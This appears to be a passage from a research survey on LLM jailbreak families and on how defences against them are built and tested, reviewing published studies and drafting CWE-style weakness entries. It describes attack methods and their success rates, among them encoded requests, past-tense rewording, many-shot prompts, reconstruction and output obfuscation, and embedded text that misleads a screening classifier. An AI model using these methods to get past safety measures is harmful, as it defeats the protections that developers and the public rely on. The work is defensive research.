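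Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, asked which activations distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which probably include the unmodified requests. They ran these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations on the prompt alone whether an attack would work.

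When the probes had seen the same kinds of attack in training, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time on three models and at least 70 per cent on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. On the missing method, average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception. The researchers concluded that different attacks exploit different features.

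Even if all the attacks share a cause, the probes may have failed on new methods because they had learned to recognise each method and predict its usual result. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can score well this way on methods it has seen. To rule this out, the researchers could train and test probes on sets in which every method succeeds equally often. They did show that changing the activations in the direction some probes indicated made models more or less likely to comply, so those probes had found more than a correlation. They also caution that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

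The two studies are compatible if different attacks cause different faults that lead to a similar failure to refuse. An encoded request might not trigger the model's signal of harmfulness, while a prompt that dictates the start of the reply might leave that signal intact but make a refusal unlikely to follow. Arditi and colleagues (2024) stopped a model from refusing by removing a single direction from its activations, which makes a common last step plausible. A developer could monitor that step for many families at once, but the earlier faults would remain, just as several different bugs can let an attacker read the same database.

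*CodeMimicry* (2026) compares 50 successful jailbreaks disguised as code with 50 that the model refused and 50 harmless pieces of code. In the later layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones lay close to the harmless code. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the model seems to have processed the successful prompts as ordinary programming. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which can distort the distances between them.

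A fault found in one model may be in a different place in another. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) uses an "acceptance direction" in Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to improve attacks, then tests the resulting prompts on six other models. The added guidance gave no consistent advantage on those models. For example, it made GCG more effective against Vicuna but less effective against GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that models represent harmfulness differently because of their design and training. Most of these experiments also require a model's weights, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest commercial models of 2026.

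### Which causes could direct a repair

The proposed causes differ in how much they would help a developer. The table compares them by whether a developer can locate the cause, whether it predicts new attacks, and whether it suggests a particular change.

| Proposed cause | Can a developer locate it? | Does it predict new attacks? | Does it direct a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Only in the training goals as a whole | Yes, in outline: any harmless instruction that makes refusal awkward | No. The developer wants the model to keep all the goals. |
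| Mismatched generalisation | Partly, once a test has exposed a gap | Yes: each new ability may bring a new attack | Only after someone names the gap |
| Lack of robustness | Hardly, even with the training data | Only that further searching will find more | No |
| Diluted attention | Not reliably, because direct measures are missing | Yes: long or distracting prompts | Partly. A filter can check the input in segments. |
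| Shallow alignment | Yes, by comparing token probabilities | Yes: other ways to change the opening | Yes, for attacks that get past the opening |
| Shared internal mechanism | In one open model at a time | Not yet | It suggests a monitor or a change to activations, but not what to retrain |

Like "improper input validation", the label "competing objectives" identifies the kind of failure in a very large number of cases, but not what a developer should change in any of them. Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. The method behind GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT rewards a model for staying close to its original predictions even during safety training, so some conflict is built in. They thought a full solution might require developers to include human values from the start of general training. That would take a research programme, which no engineer could carry out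 in response to a red team's report.

Training a model against one form of the conflict doesn't remove the conflict. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request framed the same way. Yet telling the model not to use long words, an attack they attribute to the same conflict, still worked on a quarter of the prompts.

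Mismatched generalisation is just as broad on its own, but developers can narrow it. "Safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do" is true of any model and resembles one of CWE's more abstract entries. "Safety training contains no refusals of requests in Base64" is closer to a base weakness, because a developer can search the data for such examples, add them and test the result. Shallow alignment is useful for the same reason, since it describes a specific lack of training examples in which a refusal begins after a harmful opening.

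For encoding attacks, narrowing the cause in this way produces nearly the original family, but with a specific fault identified. This works less well for role-play, because safety training already includes many refusals and probably many role-play prompts, so the developer can't simply look for a missing format. The fault may be that the model follows a character's supposed rules, that a fictional setting weakens the model's signal that a request is harmful, or that the character's first words make refusal unlikely. The label "role-play" covers all three faults, and each would need a different repair.

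## Does a fix for one example protect against the whole family?

If all members of a jailbreak family share a cause, a fix based on a few of them should also protect against the rest. Developers can test this by fixing a system against a few examples and then attacking it with others from the same family.

### What to measure before and after a fix

A full test measures the attack success rate before and after the fix on three sets of prompts: the original examples, new members of the same family, and prompts from held-out families, which the developer didn't use when building the defence. It also measures over-refusal, meaning how often the system refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Without this measurement, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

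How well a fix works on new members of a family depends on how much they differ from the examples used to develop it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests in Base64, and the attack success rate falls from 60 to 3 per cent on other Base64 requests (a relative reduction of 95 per cent) but only from 60 to 45 per cent on requests in Morse code (25 per cent). Both sets of requests belong to the encoding family, but the fix mostly protects against those in Base64.

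Measured over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests the test includes. Ordinary chat contains few questions that resemble harmful ones, so most defences refuse little of it. Borderline questions, such as which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, are a much harder test. Testing on ordinary chat estimates how many ordinary users a defence will inconvenience, while testing on borderline questions shows how well it separates harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

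### Training a model on the past tense

Safety training can fail on a very small change to a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if at least one produced an unsafe reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1 per cent for direct requests to 88 per cent. A single attempt was enough for 57 per cent of the requests.

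Asking about the past is one framing in the fictional and hypothetical family, but similar framings didn't work equally well. Questions about the future succeeded on 61 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense succeeded on 53 per cent and the future tense on only 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat historical questions as less harmful. A developer who knew only the family's name couldn't have predicted which tense needed more work.

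The experiment also shows that protection against one family can do little against another. Strings that GCG had optimised on a different model worked on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 per cent of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Putting requests in the past tense worked on 47 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65 per cent for GPT-4o, according to the same judge. R2D2, a model trained specifically against GCG, gave unsafe replies to 98 per cent of the past-tense requests, though it had also answered 23 per cent of the direct ones.

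Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In each run, they mixed the same refusals with a different amount of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on the other 50 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless ones.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
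|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74 | 3 |
| 2 per cent | 24 | 6 |
| 5 per cent | 0 | 22 |
| 10 per cent | 2 | 32 |
| 30 per cent | 0 | 61 |

The repair worked on requests the model had not seen in training, but stopping the attack completely raised over-refusal from 3 per cent to at least 22 per cent. The trade-off varies by model. With the 2 per cent mixture, the repaired model did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had 27 per cent attack success and 19 per cent over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the balance further.

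In this experiment, the narrow label "past tense" was very useful because the researchers could tell from it what examples to write. The broader label "fictional and hypothetical framing" would have given them much less guidance. But the repair test covered only new requests in the same tense, so it doesn't show whether the training also helped against future-tense questions, stories or academic framings. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, so the over-refusal figures may also miss a tendency to refuse innocent questions about history.

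### The power law for many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting allows a more precise test because its members differ in a quantity that researchers can vary, the number of invented exchanges in the prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a harmful reply, averaged over many requests. A lower value means the attack is closer to working. On the right, n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly the value falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the floor that the value approaches.

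If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with an intercept of log C and a slope of −α:

log(value) = log C − α log n

The formula also shows how many examples an attacker needs. If the attack starts to work when the value falls to some level L, then:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Suppose training doubles C but leaves α at 0.25 (a figure chosen for illustration). The attacker then needs 2^(1/0.25), or 16, times as many examples. This could protect a model that can read only a short prompt, but the attack may work again when the developer releases a version that accepts longer prompts. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to reduce α to about zero, so that more examples didn't help, or raise K above L.

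Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them on longer prompts, including some with 30. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning mainly shifted the curve, raising C but leaving α about the same. Ordinary safety training had a similar effect. On Claude 2.0, an attack that failed with 5 examples worked consistently with 256.

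An attacker can also partly offset the fix by adding a technique from a second family. When the researchers showed the model examples and also told it how to begin its replies, harmful replies became more likely at every prompt length they tried. A developer who tested the fix only against plain many-shot prompts would overestimate how many examples an attacker needs.

The slope may be hard to change because the same kind of power law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples. Anil and colleagues warn that if the attack and harmless learning share a mechanism, removing it could make models worse at learning from legitimate prompts. They also found that larger models learned faster from examples, which suggests the problem could grow as models improve.

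Defences that only change the prompt gave mixed results. Putting examples of refusals before a 205-example attack reduced its success rate from 61 to 54 per cent, while adding written warnings before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2 per cent. The researchers left the effect of the warnings on harmless requests for later work. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also demonstrates safe behaviour to the model, using one fixed example and no training. It argues that earlier studies showed models are vulnerable but did not explain why a series of harmful examples makes them comply.

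### A later study that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more optimistic result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, though this isn't a fully independent replication because Panickssery also co-authored the study by Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, and harmless tasks that the model had to learn from examples.

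They then tested the model with prompts of up to 48 examples. In one test, the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated 4 per cent of the original model's replies and all of the trained model's replies as appropriate. On harmful questions from the same source as the training data, the share rated appropriate rose from 56 to 98 per cent. It also rose on two sets of harmful questions from other sources, from 71 to 99 per cent and from 79 to 96 per cent, so the fix carried over to new questions within the family.

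After training, adding examples also helped the attack less on all four sets, though on one set it still helped somewhat. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks on that set would start working at about 256 examples, in a prompt roughly four times longer than the model's 8,192-token limit in their experiments. For those questions, training may again only raise the number of examples an attack needs.

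The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier study partly to the format of their training data. A company that hosts a model can remove the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented markers. The researchers say that without invented markers in the training data, the trained model did not generalise beyond its training set.

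The studies also differ in whether the test prompts were longer than the training prompts, which may matter more for judging whether the fix protects the whole family. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten examples and tested on prompts with up to three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the data set, so their 48-example tests weren't longer than the training prompts. Their result shows that training can protect against many-shot prompts of familiar lengths, but it doesn't show that training on short attacks teaches a model to resist much longer ones.

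The training appears to have few side effects. Over-refusal fell on a benchmark of borderline requests, and the model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before. But when judge models compared replies in ordinary conversations, they chose the original model's more often. In one comparison, Claude chose the original model's reply 53 per cent of the time and the trained model's 22 per cent. The researchers suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce this difference.

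Removing the markers, without any training, also eliminated successful attacks on three of the four sets, and an engineer can find and check the code that removes them. However, Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model resisted partly because it couldn't interpret the invented markers. A more capable model might understand them, and Anil and colleagues found that changing the format didn't alter the slope on Claude 2.0.

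### Building a defence from one example

Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken many published defences, some within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly build a defence from the first few they see. They tested this idea on six attack strategies. For each strategy, they also made a variant that the defence hadn't seen.

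| Strategy | Examples available to the defence | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model repeatedly revises a readable prompt | Also translates, misspells or breaks up words |
| ReNeLLM | The request is part of a table or program to complete | The request is part of a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | The model must add a warning instead of refusing | The prompt also dictates how the reply begins |
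| Many-shot | A series of invented harmful exchanges | A longer series |
| Crescendo | A conversation that escalates gradually | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | Two simple codes | Morse code |

The defence used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations of each observed attack, applying the same strategy to different harmful requests. The most successful method trained a classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts to screen inputs. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on the original strategies and 93.6 per cent on the variants. The averages cover GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

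When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks on the combined test sets succeeded about 12 per cent of the time. Training with the full set of imitations reduced the rate to about 1.3 per cent. This result supports training on many versions of an attack rather than only on the prompt a red team submitted.

In another method, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the attacks. With only one example per strategy, these patterns cut attack success on the original strategies more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the trained classifier did. The PHP-Nuke filter described earlier had the same weakness.

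The 93.6 per cent figure is encouraging, but some of the variants may not have been very new to the classifier. It was trained on all six strategies together, so it had already seen encoded text in the cipher attacks before it was tested on an encoded Crescendo conversation. Success on that variant doesn't necessarily mean it had learned anything general about escalation. The many-shot variant only made the attack longer. Peng and colleagues call the variants "out-of-distribution", but they don't come from families held out of training.

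The researchers also had to change the many-shot attack, because its usual form never got past the input classifier. They added a sentence to each example saying that the message was safe, and the classifier, itself a language model, followed it. To fix this, a developer would need to correct the classifier's tendency to follow the text it is checking, a weakness that the name "many-shot" doesn't describe.

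Over-refusal rose only slightly on ordinary user messages, partly because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to preserve its original refusal rate, and partly because the harmless training messages came from the same collection as the test messages. The test didn't include borderline questions, so its result can't be compared directly with the 22 per cent in the past-tense experiment.

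The researchers used the family labels mainly to choose attacks, construct variants and organise the results. For the defence itself, they gave a model only one attack at a time to imitate, because they assumed that a real defence couldn't tell which strategy each attack belonged to. A label could still help a developer decide how to vary an example, such as by trying other codes, but the experiment didn't test this.

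The method also lets some attacks succeed before the developer responds. Peng and colleagues say it suits cases where each failure does little damage but may be inadequate where a single reply could cause serious harm.

### Six attack classes and eight defences

If a class of attacks is useful for defence, the same defence should work about equally well against all its members. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models and then added eight external defences. They sorted the attacks into six classes, mainly by how the attacker produces the prompt. The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, of seven of the attacks. Prompt-Guard is Meta's small classifier for detecting jailbreaks, and a perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

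| Attack | Class | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu translation | Obfuscation | 30 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | Obfuscation | 63 | 57 | 63 | 36 |
| GCG (optimised string) | Feedback | 57 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| TAP (prompts revised using feedback) | Feedback | 65 | 59 | 65 | 19 |
| MasterKey (trained attack model) | Fine-tuning | 56 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
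| AdvPrompter (trained attack model) | Fine-tuning | 34 | 29 | 34 | 4 |
| LAA (automated search) | Heuristic | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |

Defences often had very different effects on attacks in the same class. The perplexity filter stopped most Zulu prompts but had no effect on DrAttack, although both are obfuscation attacks. It also stopped most GCG prompts but no TAP prompts, because GCG produces strange strings and TAP produces natural text. The filter's success depended more on the readability of the prompt than on its class.

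Prompt-Guard's effect was easier to predict from whether an attack starts from an existing human-written jailbreak, which Chu and colleagues call a seed, than from the attack's class. Prompt-Guard reduced the success rate of every seeded attack, including MasterKey and LAA, to 1 per cent or less. Chu and colleagues explain that the seeds make the resulting prompts resemble one another. Prompt-Guard barely affected AdvPrompter, which uses a trained attack model as MasterKey does but doesn't need a seed.

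A model can also learn to reject known prompts without becoming resistant to attacks built from them. AIM, a popular human-written jailbreak, never worked on Llama 3, but LAA, which starts from a human-written seed, succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Llama 3 answered 39 per cent of the test questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak, so it seems to have refused many of the AIM prompts because of the text around the question.

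The success rates partly reflect the choice of questions. Across the nine models, 42 per cent of plain questions already produced prohibited answers, often on topics such as political activity that the models rarely refused. The Zulu rate was lower, at 30 per cent, probably because some models handle Zulu poorly. The comparison of defences measures how many attacks get through but omits how many harmless requests each defence blocks. A filter that assigns Zulu text a low probability might reject ordinary questions from Zulu speakers.

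### Screening for harmful content

A different approach is to look for the content an attack is meant to produce, whatever form the attack takes. If a classifier can recognise the dangerous instructions in the reply, in principle it shouldn't matter whether the attacker uses a persona or a hundred invented exchanges.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) develops this approach. Developers write a "constitution" that describes harmful and acceptable content, then use language models to generate training examples of both. One classifier screens the user's input, and another screens the reply as the model generates it. The paper reports that the output classifier counters many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot prompting and GCG. When developers identify a new danger, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

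*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first system added 23 per cent to computing costs and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, or about one request in 260. The Anthropic researchers also found two ways to get past it. In a "reconstruction" attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and asks the model to reassemble them. In "output obfuscation", the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words.

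Both are forms of obfuscation, so the attack's form still mattered even though the system was trained to recognise content. In another example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78 per cent of direct harmful requests but only 27 per cent of the past-tense versions.

In Anthropic's case, however, the researchers found that disguised replies got through because the output classifier didn't receive the user's message. Without it, the classifier couldn't detect that an innocent word stood for a chemical. They replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the reply together with the conversation before it. The label "obfuscation" wouldn't have been enough to lead them to this repair, because they also needed to know which component failed and what information it lacked.

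Cunningham and colleagues tested the change by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the new one, a little less than half the rate. These counts are so small that, if both designs had the same underlying rate, a result at least this favourable to the new design would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

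Other evidence favours the exchange classifier. Testers found four attacks on the older design that answered all eight questions at that level of detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one such attack on the new design, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the older design, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce it. In the final version, a probe of the chat model's activations, which takes very little compute, checks every conversation. Only the suspicious ones go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and roughly 27 times less than the older design. It flagged 0.05 per cent of conversations in real traffic. Some of these may have been harmful, so the share of harmless conversations it flagged could be lower.

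Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence of robustness, although it comes from the company that built the system. Bounty testers also found no such jailbreak in an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme later found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

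Even an attack that gets through may be less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but its accuracy fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The researchers caution that the difference between the two suggests attackers could find methods that do less damage to the model's abilities.

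Content screening works best when the content itself is dangerous. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking, while an email requesting a bank transfer could be fraud or ordinary business. Anthropic's results cover a narrow group of weapons questions, so they don't show that the same method would work equally well for fraud or harassment. The refusal rate is low overall but may be higher for some users, such as chemists, whose legitimate questions are closer to the prohibited ones.

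### Testing on held-out families

None of these experiments systematically leaves out one family at a time while building a defence. The nearest result is R2D2's failure on past-tense requests after training against GCG, but that covers one model and one pair of attacks. The probes in the previous section also did poorly on unfamiliar attack methods, but they only predicted whether attacks would succeed and didn't block them.

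Researchers could adapt the experiment by Peng and colleagues to fill this gap. They would train the classifier on five of the six strategies and test it on the sixth, leaving out each strategy in turn. When the cipher family was left out of training, they would have to keep encoded prompts out of the Crescendo tests. They would also have to test over-refusal on borderline questions as well as ordinary chat.

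A developer could test whether the family labels themselves help by training a second classifier on the same number of attacks, chosen without regard to family. If the classifier trained on a balanced mix of families did better on new attacks, the labels would have helped the developer choose training data. If both did equally well, the variety of the examples would matter more than their family labels.

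## What would a CWE-style entry for a jailbreak family contain?

A family label would help a developer more if it came with the tests, causes and remedies found in a good CWE entry. The two drafts in this section illustrate what such entries might look like for encoding attacks and many-shot prompting. They are unofficial, and nobody has submitted them to MITRE.

### How MITRE accepts and names a weakness

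According to MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE*, anyone can propose a weakness through a short web form that requires contact details, details of the submission, related weaknesses and references. If the CWE team approves the idea, the proposer completes the *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form*. Its eight required fields are the name, summary, extended description, means of introduction, mitigations, consequences, affected platforms and an example. Real cases are recommended but not required. MITRE prefers base-level entries. If a later change would alter an entry's meaning, MITRE retires the entry and creates a new one.

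A CWE-style entry's name should state what the code was meant to do and what mistake the developer made, plus the resource and technology if relevant. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) says the name should also avoid mentioning the attack or its consequences. Jailbreak family names break this rule, as did some early CWE entries. MITRE's *Discussion of Issues in CWE Draft 6* (2007) acknowledges that entries such as "Man-in-the-Middle" described attacks.

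*The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (Christey, 2008) reported that these names sometimes led people to choose an entry even when its description clearly didn't match their flaw. One entry was called "Memory Locking", which could mean that a program fails to lock memory, locks it incorrectly or never unlocks it. "Encoding" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't indicate what the system did wrong with the encoded text.

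Christey's team identified the underlying weakness by looking for the behaviour that all instances share and asking how it was wrong. If they found several behaviours, they usually split the entry. Encoding attacks involve at least two behaviours: a filter may fail to detect a harmful request, or a chat model may decode the request and answer it. CWE-1039 already covers something close to the filter's failure, so the first draft covers only the chat model's failure.

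### A draft entry for encoding attacks

The ratings in both drafts are judgements based on MITRE's definitions. A "high" mitigation often eliminates the weakness. A "moderate" one prevents several forms of it but not all, and a "limited" one works only in some circumstances or on some forms. A "defence in depth" mitigation may reduce the damage without preventing the weakness. MITRE rates detection on a separate scale, where "moderate" means a method is widely applicable but may miss cases or raise false alarms.

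| Field | Draft content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Incomplete Coverage of Encoded Text by a Language Model's Refusal Behaviour | MITRE's naming rules |
| Description | A model refuses a harmful request in plain text but answers it in an encoding that the model can read. | Published experiments |
| Level of abstraction | Base | MITRE's definitions |
| Introduction | Training. The model learns to read encodings for which its safety training contains too few refusals. | Published experiments, indirectly |
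| Consequences | Bypass of a protection mechanism. Other effects depend on the model's tools. | Published experiments |
| Detection | Use harmless text to find which encodings the model can read, then compare its replies to plain and encoded harmful requests. Moderate. | Judgement |
| Mitigation: safety training on encoded requests | Not rated | No direct test |
| Mitigation: input classifier trained on many imitations of known attacks | Moderate | Peng and colleagues' tests on six attack strategies |
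| Mitigation: decoding the input before filtering it | Limited, because the decoder must recognise the encoding | Judgement |
| Mitigation: classifier that checks each reply together with the conversation | Defence in depth | Anthropic's tests on weapons questions |
| Observed examples | Blank | No suitable CVE record |
| Mapping notes | Use this entry only if the model can read the encoding and refuses the plain request. If a filter missed the encoded text, consider CWE-1039 as well. | Follows from the description |

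An engineer can start from the new name by listing the encodings the model can read, checking whether it refuses harmful requests in each, and adding examples to the safety training where it doesn't. This is a form of variant analysis. The draft also excludes models that reply harmlessly only because they can't read the request, while the family name "encoding" doesn't exclude them.

The draft entry may still be too broad. Wei and colleagues' Base64 experiments suggested that encoding the reply helps an attack in a different way from encoding the request. If so, more training on encoded requests might fix only part of the weakness, and the entry would need to be split again under Christey's procedure.

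### A draft entry for many-shot prompting

| Field | Draft content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Weakening of a Language Model's Refusal Behaviour by Examples of Compliance in the Prompt | MITRE's naming rules, partly |
| Description | A model becomes more likely to answer a harmful request as the prompt includes more examples of an assistant answering such requests. | Published experiments |
| Level of abstraction | Class, provisionally, because the description doesn't suggest a specific way to prevent the weakness | Judgement |
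| Introduction | Training, which teaches the model to continue patterns. Integration, if the product lets users imitate the assistant's turns. | Published experiments |
| Consequences | Bypass of a protection mechanism. Other effects depend on the model's tools. | Published experiments |
| Detection | Increase the number of examples and measure the harmful replies. Repeat with harmless text of the same length. Moderate. | Judgement |
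| Mitigation: safety training on many-shot attacks | Moderate for prompts no longer than those in training. Not rated for longer ones. | Two studies with different results |
| Mitigation: removing markers that separate the speakers' turns | Limited | Ackerman and Panickssery's tests on one small model |
| Mitigation: warnings before and after the user's text | Limited | One test by Anil and colleagues |
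| Mitigation: input classifier | Moderate | Peng and colleagues' tests |
| Observed examples | Blank | No suitable CVE record |
| Mapping notes | Use this entry only if adding examples makes harmful replies more likely and adding harmless text doesn't. If the user's text contains forged turn markers, consider CWE-1427 as well. | Follows from the description |

Removing "many" from this family's name means nobody has to decide how many examples are enough. A prompt with one invented exchange belongs to the family if that exchange weakens the model's refusals. The description also gives the tester a quantity to measure: how quickly the attack improves as the number of examples grows.

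The new name is less useful for repairs, because it describes an effect on the model without identifying a mistake. Christey criticised an older name, "Overflow of static internal buffer", for the same reason. The programmer's mistake was leaving a piece of data open to modification, and the overflow was only one possible result. For many-shot prompting, the nearest thing to a mistake is that the model learns from harmful examples as it does from harmless ones. A developer can't simply remove the model's ability to learn from examples, because users rely on it.

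### Which fields have evidence

Published experiments on several models support the descriptions and consequences in both drafts and, less directly, the accounts of how each weakness arises. A developer could use these fields before testing a particular product.

Other details must be tested on a specific model version. These include which encodings the model can read, how many examples an attacker needs, and how well a mitigation works. A parameterised query separates commands from data in any program that uses it correctly, so MITRE can recommend it without testing each program. But a classifier that works well with one chat model may work less well with another that can read more encodings, so the mitigation ratings in the drafts are only starting points.

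MITRE's rating scale for mitigations also leaves out how often a fix blocks harmless use, which matters for jailbreaks. Its scale for detection does account for false reports. Blocking all encoded text might rate well against the first weakness, even though programmers often have good reasons to paste encoded data. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense training stopped the attack completely, it also raised over-refusal. An editor could record such results in the optional notes on effectiveness, but only for the model and requests that someone tested.

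The fields for how common each weakness is and how likely its consequences are remain blank because there isn't enough evidence to estimate either. The lack of observed examples is less serious because MITRE, in its early plans for filling in CWE, expected that some weaknesses had not yet been publicly reported in off-the-shelf products.

The example that MITRE requires is harder to provide for the encoding draft. Submitters usually show faulty code and then a corrected version, and a reader can copy a SQL injection fix into another program. A submitter could describe the encoding failure without printing a working prompt, but the corrected version might be a retrained model that readers can't inspect.

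The two drafts also lack an obvious parent, because neither CWE-1039 nor CWE-1427 covers a chat model's failure to refuse a request it understands. MITRE might need a new class that covers safety behaviour but not everything a model can do. The detailed submission form has no option for a weakness introduced during training.

### Records for individual AI flaws

Results for one model version belong in a record of that specific flaw, much as details of individual products go in CVE rather than CWE. Researchers have proposed several such records for AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggests a system of Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), modelled on CVE. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. This can include a jailbreak that exposes no private data, which CVE may not cover.

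*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a related system in which a neutral body would assign CFE numbers after reporters and model providers had investigated a safety problem. Problems would have to meet standards of statistical validity, which makes sense for jailbreaks because a model's replies vary. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates and tags, so that a company such as Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama version.

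The most detailed recent proposal is a reporting form that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing forms and schemes and consulted 49 experts. The number of fields ranged from 7 in one of OpenAI's forms to 53 in the ATLAS form. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open text box. Developers said they also needed the version, the location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

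FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields but requires only six. The core record identifies the reporter and the system, classifies and describes the flaw, lists its impacts and gives the time. Reporters may add statistical evidence and steps to reproduce the flaw. Requiring so few fields should encourage more people to report, but a developer may receive a valid report without enough information to repeat the attack.

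These proposals resemble CVE much more than CWE. Several developers can learn about the same flaw from a record, but the record doesn't identify a cause shared with other flaws or a remedy for the whole class. Longpre and colleagues' form does match the factors behind a flaw to CWE entries, but their example is CWE-20, the overly broad entry for input validation. With narrower AI entries, the same matching could lead a developer to more specific tests.

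### One finding from report to retest

Suppose a red team gets a chatbot to answer an encoded harmful request. The team's report includes the model version, the encoding, the product's settings and the reply.

The developer repeats the encoded request 50 times, then sends the plain request 50 times. The chatbot answers the encoded request 20 times and never answers the plain one. The difference is large, but the plain request's true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

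The developer then tests the input filter and the chat model separately. The filter catches the plain request but misses the encoded one, and the chat model answers the encoded request without the filter. The finding therefore fits both the encoding draft and CWE-1039.

Next, the developer looks for variants. The developer tests 12 encodings with harmless sentences and finds that the model can read eight. The model answers some harmful requests in six of those eight, including the one in the report. Maple and colleagues recommend testing several variants of each attack mechanism and documenting how testers generate them, so that others can repeat the work. The developer uses three of the six affected encodings to build a fix and holds out the other three to test it. These should differ in kind from the three used to build the fix, because a small change to a familiar code would be too easy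 a test. The developer also holds out some harmful requests, to check that the fix hasn't merely taught the model to refuse particular topics.

There are three main ways to respond:

- **Training data.** The developer can add refusals of encoded requests to the safety training, along with harmless encoded requests that the model should answer. This addresses the weakness in the chat model and may protect every product that uses it, but a company that builds on another firm's model usually can't do it.
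- **A classifier.** The developer can add a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation. This may be quicker than retraining, and it can catch attacks that the input filter misses. The chat model would still have the weakness if someone used it without the classifier.
- **A product change.** If users only need to enter an order number, the product can reject everything else. This isn't practical for a general chatbot.

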